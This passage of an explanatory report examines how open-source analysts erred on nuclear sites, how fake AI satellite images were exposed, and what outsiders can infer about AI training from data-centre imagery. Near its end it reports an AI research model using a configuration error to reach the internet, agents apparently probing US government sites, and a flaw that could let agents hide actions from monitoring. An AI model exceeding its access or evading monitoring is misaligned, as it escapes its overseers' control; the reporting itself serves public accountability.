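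Lars-Erik De Geer, a physicist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, argued in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012) that a nuclear test best explained the detected radionuclides. His evidence included barium-140. Barium is a solid, so the surrounding rock would normally trap it underground. But barium-140 forms from a type of xenon gas that lasts only seconds and can leak out before it decays. If the xenon did leak out, it must have done so almost immediately after the uranium or plutonium split, as might happen in a poorly sealed explosion.

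Barium-140 then decays into lanthanum-140 at a known rate, so the ratio between the two can be used to date the release. De Geer dated it to around 11 May. But the mixture of xenon isotopes did not fit a single explosion in May, so he proposed that an earlier one in April had left some xenon behind in the same chamber. He estimated their yields at 50 to 200 tonnes of TNT.

Bombs set off in close contact with rock should have shaken the ground enough for seismometers to detect. David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards, seismologists at Columbia University, searched the public records of a station in north-eastern China for the days in De Geer's scenarios. They compared the recordings with signals from known North Korean tests and found no match. In 2012 they concluded that an ordinary underground explosion of more than about a tonne would have been detectable near the test site on those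 days. De Geer's explanation could be right only if something had muffled the explosion, such as a large cavity around the bomb, or if the explosion had been much smaller or somewhere else.

In 2015, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen of the University of Science and Technology of China reported a tiny seismic event near the test site in *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010 in North Korea*. They put its magnitude at about 1.4, judged from its waves that it was an explosion, and estimated its yield at about three tonnes. This seemed to support De Geer, although the event was a day later than his preferred date and the estimated yield was at most one-fifteenth of his.

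Seismologists tell a small explosion from a small earthquake by comparing two types of wave. Compression waves push and pull the rock in the direction they travel, as sound does in air. Shear waves move the rock from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it produces relatively strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces relatively strong shear waves.

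The waves also arrive at different times. Compression waves travel through the earth's crust at roughly six kilometres a second and shear waves at about three and a half. A station 200 kilometres away would therefore record the shear waves some 24 seconds after the compression waves, and a seismologist can measure each group separately. The ratio used is:

strength of compression waves ÷ strength of shear waves

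A high ratio of compressional to shear waves suggests an explosion, and a low one suggests an earthquake. No single dividing line works everywhere, because explosions also produce some shear waves and the rock along the route weakens each wave type by a different amount. The difference is usually clearest at high frequencies, but those signals fade fastest with distance. Seismologists therefore compare a doubtful event with known explosions and earthquakes from the same region, preferably recorded at the same stations.

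In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (2017), Kim, Richards, Schaff and Koch compared the event's ratios with those of known explosions and earthquakes in the area and found that it resembled the earthquakes. The waves that Zhang and Wen had interpreted as support for a nuclear test were therefore evidence against one.

The reanalysis removed the best seismic evidence for a test, but it didn't rule one out or explain the radioactive traces in De Geer's measurements. Even if the seismic event was an earthquake, an explosion could have happened at another time, as long as it was too small or too well muffled for seismometers to detect. The traces might also have come from a reactor or laboratory, but that explanation would have to account for the barium as well as the xenon.

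### Why the instrument records helped more

Nobody could visit the supposed test chamber either, but the seismologists had two advantages over the analysts who studied Kangson and Wollo-ri. They could examine the same recordings and repeat each other's calculations, and they could compare the doubtful event with many known ones. North Korea had announced its nuclear tests and could not stop other countries from recording them. The same stations had recorded both those tests and ordinary earthquakes, so the seismologists knew what each kind of signal looked like.

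Lewis's team put its historical satellite images of Kangson online in 2018, so critics could study the same building, but this did not settle the dispute. Analysts had only a few known enrichment plants for comparison and could not agree on which features every plant must have. In the Wollo-ri dispute, the most useful evidence came from existing counts, such as Bogle's count of monuments. A similar survey of walls, flats and guard posts at North Korean factories would show how unusual Wollo-ri is.

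Even at Kangson, progress depended on North Korea's decision to publish photographs. It seems to have wanted to advertise its production of weapons material, and a government that preferred secrecy would have had no reason to release them. Progress also depended on someone having kept satellite images from the building's construction, which let Lewis compare the interior photographs with the building's frame as recorded up to 22 years earlier. Dill and colleagues dated key construction at Wollo-ri to 2000, so old satellite images might help there too if a photograph of the interior ever becomes public.

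Unresolved claims also make the analysts' record harder to judge. After Heinonen's article in December 2020, a list of open-source errors might reasonably have included Kangson as a probable false alarm. By 2026 the claim looked like a successful discovery, and Heinonen's rejection of it looked like the error. Anyone who counts Wollo-ri as an error or a success today could be wrong in the same way.

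## How were the errors found, and who admitted them?

The outcome is now reasonably clear in eight of the disputes over nuclear sites and arsenals. The table lists the mistaken claim in each, including the argument that Kangson was not an enrichment plant, which is very probably wrong. Times are measured from publication, and a dash means the timing is uncertain.

| Mistaken claim | Published | Who refuted it | Means | First serious challenge | Resolution | Did the authors retract? |
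|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khushab's second reactor could exceed 1,000 megawatts | July 2006 | Lewis, Cochran, later Patton | New reading of the ring, then the cooling towers | 3 days | About 4 years | Partly, in 2015 |
| China may have 3,000 warheads | September 2011 | Kulacki, Lewis, Kristensen | Origin of the number, limits on plutonium | Within 3 months | About 3 months | No |
| Syria built the Hasakah mill for centrifuges | November 2011 | Krüger, Lewis | Chief engineer, 1984 satellite image | 8 days before publication | Under a month | None known |
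| Lavizan-3 is an enrichment site | February 2015 | Baxter, Lewis, Krüger | Visitor, older images, origin of a photograph | 2 days | About a week | No |
| A seismic event in May 2010 was a nuclear test | 2015 | Kim and colleagues | Comparison with known earthquakes | About 2 years | About 2 years | None known |
| Islands near Sohae hold military sites | May 2017 | 38 North | State media, older images | – | – | None known |
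| Iran was hiding an excavation at Sanjarian | June 2021 | Iran's UN mission, then the Institute | Footage of a television series | Within 5 days | 6 days | The Institute did, The Intel Lab did not |
| Kangson is not an enrichment plant | December 2020 | Lewis, NK Pro, later the IAEA | North Korean photographs, older images | Nearly 4 years | Nearly 4 years, without a visit | No |

In four of the eight cases, critics objected within a week of publication or before it. A clear answer took between six days and about four years, depending mostly on whether the deciding evidence already existed. For Khushab, that evidence was the cooling towers, which Pakistan had not yet built when the argument began. In the Syrian case, the mill's engineer could be reached with a few telephone calls.

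### Five ways to correct a claim

People who had been inside a building gave some of the quickest answers. Jürgen Grobe, who built the Syrian mill, still listed the project on his company's website, so the evidence of his role did not rest on his memory alone. According to Krüger in Arms Control Wonk, Grobe also drove back to Al-Hasakah in 1991 and found the factory running badly but still spinning cotton and polyester. The 1984 satellite image could show only that the building existed, so his visit was useful evidence of its purpose.

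Witnesses with a stake in the outcome can also help if they mention something others can check. Iran's UN mission named the television series, which anyone could then watch. Pakistan's ambassador told The Washington Times (2006) that the new Khushab reactor was far smaller than 1,000 megawatts, but he declined to give production figures. American officials cited intelligence that outsiders could not see, according to AFP's *US Says New Pakistani Nuclear Reactor Not Very Powerful* (2006). Business Recorder (2006) reported that Albright responded by pointing to the Bush administration's poor record on nuclear intelligence. That was a reasonable ground for doubt, but the ambassador and the officials were right.

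Older satellite images have the advantage of predating the dispute. In *How did commercial satellite imagery help us solve the Matiran mystery?*, Lewis points out that images from the construction period are especially useful because a finished structure is easier to camouflage than a building site. He also acknowledges that the images of Matiran, the supposed Lavizan-3 site, raised serious doubts about the claim without conclusively disproving it.

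Analysts can also trace a piece of evidence to its origin, which shows how much support a claim has left but seldom shows that the claim is false. After Lewis's team traced the photograph of the lead-lined door to a manufacturer, the NCRI had to rely mainly on unnamed sources, who could still have been right about the basement. Tracing the 2,350 figure showed that Karber had no good evidence for it, but it took Kristensen's plutonium calculation to show that the true number was probably far lower.

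Sometimes critics accept a measurement but dispute its meaning, as Cochran did when he interpreted the Khushab ring as shielding. In Arms Control Wonk's *Pakistani Pu Reactor and Reprocessing*, Lewis called this a "pretty compelling rebuttal" and said he would try to post Cochran's engineering sources for others to review. Readers could look up Cochran's reactor drawings, but Albright and Brannan had relied partly on people they did not name. "Knowledgeable sources" had told them that the first reactor's vessel was much smaller, and the Institute's unnamed expert, whom readers could not question, supported the figure of 1,000 megawatts.

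If none of this is enough, analysts may have to wait for an observation that can distinguish between the rival explanations. Cochran expected the cooling towers to settle the argument in "the next year or so", but steam did not appear above them for more than three years. Other specialists could still reach a judgement in the meantime. In a journal article accepted before anyone saw the steam, Mian (2009) estimated that the Khushab reactors together could have made about 450 kilograms of plutonium by 2020. By the Institute's 2006 estimate, the second reactor alone would have made that much in less than two and a half years.

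The Institute was more patient with the later building at Khushab that was probably a coal-fired power station. The Institute for Science and International Security (2017) says it first drew attention to the site in early 2015 and published three more assessments over the following year. It did not identify the building as a reactor, because the images showed no distinctive features. The Institute could therefore bring the site to other people's attention without having to retract anything later.

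### What the Institute admitted about Sanjarian

Albright and Burkhard open the Institute's statement on Sanjarian by accusing unnamed people of spreading falsehoods to cover up Iran's nuclear weapons work and of trying to exploit a "misinterpretation". They attribute the misinterpretation to The Intel Lab, which one of the Institute's key consultants supported.

Several paragraphs later, Albright and Burkhard admit that the Institute's central staff "did not vet this report as well as we should have", but in the same sentence they call the two analysts' motivation sound. They then write that the camouflage claim "was incorrect and needs correcting", and again decline to fault the analysts' motives.

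In a quick retraction, Albright and Burkhard identify the claim that was wrong and publish the evidence against it. By comparison, the Institute took nine years to lower its Khushab estimate.

The analysts' good intentions are a reason not to accuse them of dishonesty, but they don't show that the analysts read the images correctly. Albright and Burkhard argue that suspicion was justified because Iran had repeatedly deceived inspectors, but that suspicion may also have made a weak interpretation easier to accept.

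They also describe the site's nuclear history as the underlying point of the Fox News report. But by their own account the site had been public since 2009, and the news in June 2021 was the supposed concealment. Their complaint is fair in one respect, because the Iranian official who identified the film crew did not mention that it was working next to a former weapons site.

Towards the end, Albright and Burkhard compare the mistake to a scene in the 1987 film *The Untouchables*. The government agent Eliot Ness raids a building but finds no illegal alcohol, and the gangster Al Capone gloats. Capone later goes to prison. The comparison presents the mistake as a failed first attempt to catch a guilty party. They add that those who used the mistake to attack the US government or the IAEA had shown how "corrupt and desperate" Iran's government and its media were. But the Institute had just confirmed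 that the Iranian statement about the film crew was true.

Albright and Burkhard don't explain who should have checked the analysis or how the Institute would review such work in future. A better search might have prevented the error. *Renewed Activity at the Sanjarian and Golab Dareh Amad Sites*, a later Institute article by Albright and Faragasso (2024), cites a behind-the-scenes video of the series dated 16 February 2021, almost four months before the Fox News report. An analyst would have had to search in Persian or think of a film crew to find it, which is easier in hindsight.

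### What stayed online

The Intel Lab did not follow the Institute's example. In April 2026 the web page of The Intel Lab (2021) still described the place as a "probable" concealment site.

Fox News updated its story but did not withdraw it. A copy of the story from 10 June 2021, in Prophecy Update's *Satellite Images Of Iran Nuclear Site Raise Alarms* (2021), does not include Iran's denial or mention a television series. The version online in June 2026, Fox News' *Satellite images of Iran nuclear site raise alarms as IAEA meets*, includes both. It keeps the original description of "unusual activity" and has no correction notice.

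The updated story also understates what the Institute admitted. According to Fox News, the Institute acknowledged that a crew had filmed at part of the facility but said it was "not clear" whether the trenches were dug solely for the show. This account omits that the Institute considered the camouflage claim incorrect. In the next paragraph, Itay Bar-Lev of The Intel Lab stands by his analysis and says that the film set "has been identified as a cover-up", without saying by whom.

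Ynet's *Satellite images show activity at Iran nuclear site exposed by Israel* had meanwhile repeated the claim. On 25 June, eleven days after the Institute's statement, Iran Times' *Very suspicious* (2021) still presented it as an open disagreement between Fox News and the Iranian government.

Even the Institute's own wording has shifted. In September 2024 Albright and Faragasso wrote of a "purported 'TV film shoot'" and of "supposed" lighting panels in a picture from the set. They cited the 2021 statement but did not repeat its admission. Their article was mainly about other evidence. Anonymous Western officials had told the Institute that weapons specialists were working at Sanjarian again, and satellite images showed more cars and a probable new checkpoint at the former weapons site itself. That evidence needs to be assessed separately, but someone who read only the 2024 article could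 easily conclude that the filming was still in doubt.

### Does publishing a rumour help to test it?

Lewis thought the Associated Press had done the public a service by reporting the suspicion about the Syrian mill. After he first wrote about the site, three knowledgeable people told him that they already knew of it. He argued in Arms Control Wonk that the rumour was therefore already influencing policy, while few people could check it. If Syria had fully admitted to building a reactor, officials who had heard about the mill might have whispered that it was confessing only because it had another route to a bomb.

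Lewis's example of the danger was a false alarm in 2005, when American officials expected a North Korean nuclear test, partly because of talk that North Korea had built a reviewing stand for dignitaries to watch from, which did not exist. One American official said the stand was never part of an official briefing, but talk of it was "all over the place". Lewis believed this made the story more dangerous, because nobody had to defend it and anyone could embellish it. Some officials described the stand to a reporter as luxurious.

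The way the Syrian claim collapsed supports Lewis's argument. Krüger had come across the mill's name and satellite image in May 2011 but had not worked out the full story. He started making calls only in November, after a reader of Lewis's blog wrote that the Germans ought to be able to verify where the machines came from. Publication gave a reporter with the right contacts a question he could answer.

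But publication also led others to rely on the claim before anyone had tested it. On the day of the AP story, Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American policy research group, published *A Syrian Centrifuge Plant?* (Henderson 2011). It argued that governments should use "the new revelations" to overcome Syrian obstruction of inspectors and that Washington should press Pakistan for access to Khan. Henderson acknowledged that the building was now a textile plant, and sensibly suggested checking the thickness of its concrete floor. The refutation came within weeks, but a copy of his article from about 2022 contains no correction.

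The Georgetown study caused more disruption. It led to congressional hearings, and Defense One reports that officials had to spend time rechecking and defending assessments that were already accurate. It also shows that public criticism can refute a claim without preventing its reuse, which is a problem for Lewis's argument. Lewis had publicly traced the 2,350 figure in 2004, but Karber still used it in 2011.

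False alarms can also help the accused government. Iran's mission used the Sanjarian mistake to dismiss the Fox News report, and the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned newspaper, ran a story about the confusion. In May 2025, when the NCRI made its claim about the Rainbow Site, Iran's foreign minister mocked "Very Scary Satellite Images", as Iran International reported. There is no sign that he had Sanjarian in mind, but a record of public mistakes makes such dismissals easier to believe, even when the analysis is correct.

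Lewis's argument is strongest for rumours that already circulate among officials and that outsiders can test. The Syrian claim gave critics a location, a company name and machines with manufacturers' logos to check, much more than a claim based only on unnamed sources would. The way a rumour is published also matters. Lewis's first post set out innocent and guilty explanations and asked readers for help. It exposed the rumour to the same scrutiny as a news story would have, but did not tell readers that Syria had been caught.

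### Review and ethics

Independent analysts have no binding rules for finding or admitting errors. Krawec's guide covers the wording of conclusions, but review is voluntary, and much of it happens after publication, when other analysts respond on blogs. The Institute welcomed comments on Khushab in 2006 and published its reply to Cochran, so readers could compare the two arguments. By then, a national newspaper had printed the figure of 40 to 50 bombs a year on its front page.

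Corrections need checking too. In his later article on Matiran, Lewis dates the AP's Syrian story to 2009, two years too early. He also writes that East Germany built the mill in the early 1990s, after the country had ceased to exist, though he gives the correct decade in the next sentence. These errors don't affect his conclusion, but they could mislead someone who relied on his summary alone.

Open-source analysis raises ethical concerns besides accuracy. To confirm that the man who had visited Matiran was real, Lewis's team worked out his hobbies and marital status and found his photograph, according to Defense One. The check made his account more credible, but he had only uploaded some car journeys to a map and had not agreed to be involved in a nuclear dispute. A false claim can also harm an ordinary business. Baxter noticed that within days of the NCRI's news conference, someone had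 relabelled the Matiran site on Wikimapia, a public online map, to match the allegation.

True findings carry a different risk, because publishing a method can show a government how to evade it. David Schmerler, a colleague of Lewis, used objects in a photograph to measure a North Korean nuclear device and to find the building where the photograph was taken. North Korea's next photograph of a warhead showed it in an otherwise empty room. Defense One notes that nobody knows whether his work prompted the change. Analysts therefore have some reason to withhold details of their methods, but that makes their claims harder to check.

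### Fabricated satellite images

Every satellite image behind the claims in the table was genuine, and the errors came from interpretation. During the war with Iran in 2026, social media users also encountered satellite images that artificial intelligence (AI) had generated or altered.

The *Tehran Times* posted before-and-after pictures of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers traced the fake "after" picture to a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain. A row of cars was in exactly the same positions in the real image and in the supposed aftermath of an attack. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) dated the original to 10 February 2025 and counted over 950,000 views of the post.

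Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and authentic commercial satellite images showed damage there. So a fake picture does not prove that the event it depicts never happened, just as the photograph of the door could not prove what was under Matiran. A source's claims also need checking even if it has been right before, because the newspaper that posted this fake had been right about the film crew at Sanjarian five years earlier.

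Fact-checkers exposed other fakes through visible mistakes. One image had gibberish where its coordinates should have been, and another showed several plumes of smoke over a refinery in Qatar at nearly identical stages, which suggested that someone had copied a single plume. Some images carried a watermark from Google's AI tools. These clues may become rarer as AI tools improve. One automatic detector rated a fake as 73 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but DW warns that such detectors also flag genuine images.

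A more durable check is to identify the satellite that took the picture. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, an image's contents and time stamp can reveal roughly where the satellite was. Many satellites' orbits are public, so analysts can often match that position to a particular satellite and then look for the original image in its operator's archive. An image with no matching satellite overhead would be highly suspect. Analysts also need to check who published the image, because an account on X used the stolen logo of MizarVision, a real Chinese satellite-intelligence company, to spread invented pictures of burning oil fields.

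These checks depend on access to real images. Glaser (2023) listed the lack of such access as a challenge in a presentation on faked geographical data. During the war, many commercial operators restricted their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting, and DW found that fabricated images took their place. When militants attacked the airport at Niamey in Niger, the satellite company Vantor had its own images and could show that pictures of a burning terminal were false, according to Chopra.

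### Why these cases give no error rate

It is tempting to count the mistaken claims and conclude that open-source analysts are often wrong, or to compare them with the discoveries and conclude that they are usually right. Neither calculation is possible, because the table contains only errors that somebody caught. Their number depends on three things:

errors caught = claims published × share that are wrong × share of wrong claims that someone catches

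The same table of eight caught errors could result from 100 claims, if 16 per cent were wrong and critics caught half of the errors, or from 1,000 claims, if 1 per cent were wrong and critics caught 80 per cent of the errors. The first group of analysts would be 16 times as error-prone as the second.

The share of errors caught probably also varies by subject. Lewis took part in correcting five of the eight claims, so the list partly reflects what interested him and what his colleagues had the skills to check. A wrong label on an obscure North Korean warehouse might never attract the critics that a dramatic claim about Iran attracts within days. The correction times are also biased, because the table leaves out errors that nobody has found yet, some of which may be decades old.

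To estimate an error rate, someone would have to list many published claims before knowing how they turned out, follow all of them for years, and report how many remained unresolved. The claims about Wollo-ri and the Rainbow Site are still unresolved.

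## What can outsiders see of an AI training run?

A large data centre usually needs rows of outdoor machinery to cool its chips. Satellites can photograph that machinery, so outsiders can estimate how much computing the site could do. They can learn much less about what the computers are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one.

### Estimating a data centre's size from its cooling

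Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation estimates the size of the large AI data centres in its public database. The search for a data centre usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A large plain building could also be a warehouse or a factory, so they look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation.

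They then measure the cooling units. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the number and width of its fans and the area it covers. Counting the fans requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres or better. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit stated how much water the towers could handle, which implies a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

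The next step is to convert cooling capacity into power:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units must also remove. The peak overhead is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of around 1.3. An analyst who has only a figure for facility power can divide it by about 1.3 to estimate IT power. Mistaking facility power for IT power would overstate the computing capacity by roughly 30 per cent.

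Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power. If facility power is 1.2 times IT power, the computers in the Omaha building could therefore use between 175 and 210 megawatts.

The last step is to estimate the chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

IT power per chip includes each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network. Outsiders often don't know which chips a site contains, so the researchers infer the type from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

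When a company discloses its chips, outsiders can estimate a site's power from its chips, rather than the reverse. Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX stated in a share-offering document that the first group of computers there had about 110,000 Nvidia processors and used about 210 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed this was the power of the servers and added 14 per cent for other IT equipment, which gave 239 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts per processor. Each processor has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so the group came to 278,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers estimates of power from known chips more trustworthy than estimates from cooling, but companies often don't disclose the information needed to make them.

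### How far off the estimates could be

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere between half and double the model's estimate. The errors found so far are smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true capacity. Where they had another estimate to compare it with, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so it may do worse at new sites.

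Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At that accuracy, an estimate of 300 megawatts would leave a one-in-five chance that the true value is below 214 or above 420 megawatts.

Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a larger error. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they got 1,500 megawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Similarly, at Khushab, the Institute mistook a ring, which was probably shielding, for a reactor vessel.

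Comparing separate sources helps catch such errors. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, the researchers compared six estimates of facility power, some based on direct reports and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and they settled on 147. But their cooling model does not cover every design. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

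### What images can and cannot show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in detail, one of them a data centre that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. Satellite images showed that the foundations were unfinished on 3 April and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The image analyst, who had also worked on the Epoch database, allowed that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images were clearly a better guide to progress than the press release.

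The oldest image of Ajman matters more for the search for hidden sites. It was taken in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, and shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Someone watching the area would have known that a building project was starting, but nothing in the image identified it as a data centre.

The other site was Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extras, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting worked well because the turbines stand outdoors and the permits set a definite limit.

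Satellite images cannot show chips, racks or indoor chillers. They can show a cooling fan but not its speed, so they indicate how much power a site could use better than how much it is using. Vehicles at a finished data centre show only that staff are probably there. The Federation of American Scientists also found images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Small ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and even very large ones may look too generic to recognise without a tip about their location.

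Images taken during construction can reveal more, as they did at Kangson. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to see where the builders plan to put the rows of racks and estimate how many there will be. But the layout would show only how many computers the hall could hold.

### Capacity is not use

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic had moved in by the start of June, because the company's announcement said it would get access by the end of May. It reports that an image from 15 June showed no major changes since February apart from new solar panels beside the building, so the whole site had apparently switched to a new user with no visible sign.

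Even the capacity estimate can change for reasons unrelated to the chips. In September 2025 the researchers lowered their estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 megawatts, while some chillers were missing, new cooling towers were being installed and a substation was not yet connected. They restored the higher figure in November, though the chips were probably in the building throughout.

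A site can also have several tenants. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes software for programmers. It does not estimate how much of the site each company uses, and the contracts that would show this are often secret. Any of the three could be training a model, serving customers or doing unrelated computing.

The size of a training run therefore depends on several things that images don't show:

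computation in the run = peak speed of the site × duration × share of the site × share of peak speed achieved

In August 2026 Colossus 2 had an estimated peak speed of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, so it could perform at most about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. In an invented example, one tenant uses a third of the site for those 90 days, and its chips average 40 per cent of their peak speed. Its run totals about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, less than a seventh of the maximum. Outsiders can estimate the site's peak speed fairly well, but they usually have to guess the run's length, the tenant's share of the site and the chips' average speed. The site's capacity sets an upper limit on what it can do, much as the cooling towers at Khushab did for the reactor.

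### What "hidden training run" can mean

Someone who alleges a hidden training run may mean that a developer has built a secret data centre. Satellite images, permits and electricity supplies can be used to check this claim directly, and they help more the larger the alleged site is. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in two years' time might use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, this would require about 2,100 megawatts of IT power, more than twice that site's capacity in August 2026. A single site that large would be hard to overlook. Smaller runs need much less power, and permits are harder to find in many countries than in the United States.

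Chip sales offer another check, similar to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Epoch AI compared the chips in its database with estimated worldwide sales and calculated in November 2026 that it had located about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary data centres, since the researchers concentrate on large, recent ones. Unlocated chips are therefore very weak evidence of a secret site, though the method may become more useful as coverage improves.

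A developer could also run undeclared training inside a known data centre. Photographs would then be almost useless, because the building would look the same whatever its computers were doing. Thermal images might show whether the site was operating. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But the heat might come from serving customers' requests rather than from training.

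Evidence about such a run has to come from inside, for example from job records, employees or inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Those that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that they were running the code they claimed.

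*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for proving a data centre is doing only permitted work aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to check, because it is easier to verify that a building is idle.

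An accuser may instead allege that a developer has spread one run over several sites. Each site might be publicly known and have an ordinary purpose, and no single site's capacity would limit the size of the run. Satellite images could help show that the sites exist, and company records might show that one firm owns or rents them all. But firms commonly use several sites, and Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio is spread over more than one. To support the allegation, an analyst would need evidence, such as network records, contracts or testimony from people involved, that computers at different sites were training the same model.

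### How a data centre differs from an enrichment plant

These limits are more severe than the ones nuclear analysts face. The table compares the two kinds of facility.

| | Enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | Centrifuges and uranium-handling equipment, which have few other uses together | Chips that companies sell in large numbers and that can train models or run them |
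| Material traces | Uranium particles that inspectors can collect and analyse | Nothing comparable, only digital records |
| Innocent look-alikes | Many from outside, very few from inside | Many from outside, and other data centres even from inside |
| Ordinary reasons for secrecy | Protecting sensitive technology and preventing attacks | Competition, tenants' contracts and local opposition |

The most important difference between nuclear and AI monitoring is probably how easily an observer can tell what a site is for by looking at its equipment. If inspectors had found a hall of working centrifuges under the identity-card factory in Tehran, they would have known it was an enrichment site. A visitor to a data hall would see the same racks whether the chips were training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

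Inspectors also have less to collect from a training run than at a nuclear site such as Turquzabad, because a training run leaves no particles on the walls. It produces a model and usually some records, but these are stored on the owner's computers, and an inspector would need permission or legal authority to read them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one way to check future AI agreements and cites the IAEA's imagery team as a precedent. However, the IAEA can often follow up a suspicious image by visiting the site and taking samples.

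Secrecy is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing when ordinary companies have good reasons for it. In November 2026, OpenAI said it would avoid nondisclosure agreements when negotiating data-centre deals (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*). Two days earlier, American voters had backed candidates who wanted curbs on data centres. Bass also cites the research group Data Center Watch, which counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that local opposition had disrupted in the second quarter of the year. A developer may therefore keep quiet about a planned site simply to avoid local opposition.

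A large data centre is easier to find than a small enrichment laboratory in one respect, because it needs so much electricity. A site like Colossus 1 needs hundreds of megawatts, and supplying that much power requires new substations or turbines.

### Could anyone have confirmed OpenAI's pause?

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had stopped the affected training run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The news became public around 25 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) described the decision more simply as a pause in training the latest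 models.

OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. The wider pause may have been shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. Anyone who started checking when the news came out had about six days before training resumed.

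Outsiders would also have had little to look for. The pause covered only the most capable models, so OpenAI could have continued to train smaller ones and serve customers with existing ones. It rents computing from other companies, and the details are often secret. A building might have cooled down because of maintenance, and OpenAI could have been telling the truth even if every building had stayed warm. An ordinary-looking satellite image would therefore have been about as likely with a pause as without one.

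No news outlet appears to have reported an outside attempt to confirm the pause, though outsiders did investigate other parts of OpenAI's conduct. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Outsiders have some chance of noticing an agent that acts on someone else's website, but not training that stays on the company's own computers.

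Two other evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. The reported findings concerned security and monitoring, not whether training had stopped.

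The lack of outside confirmation is no reason to think OpenAI's statement was false, because checking it would have required a complete list of the computing OpenAI was using and records of the jobs running on it. In December, the blogger thezvi mentioned in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could confirm a future pause only if they had access to those records and to every site where OpenAI rents computing.

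## Which public claims about AI computing have been wrong or disputed?

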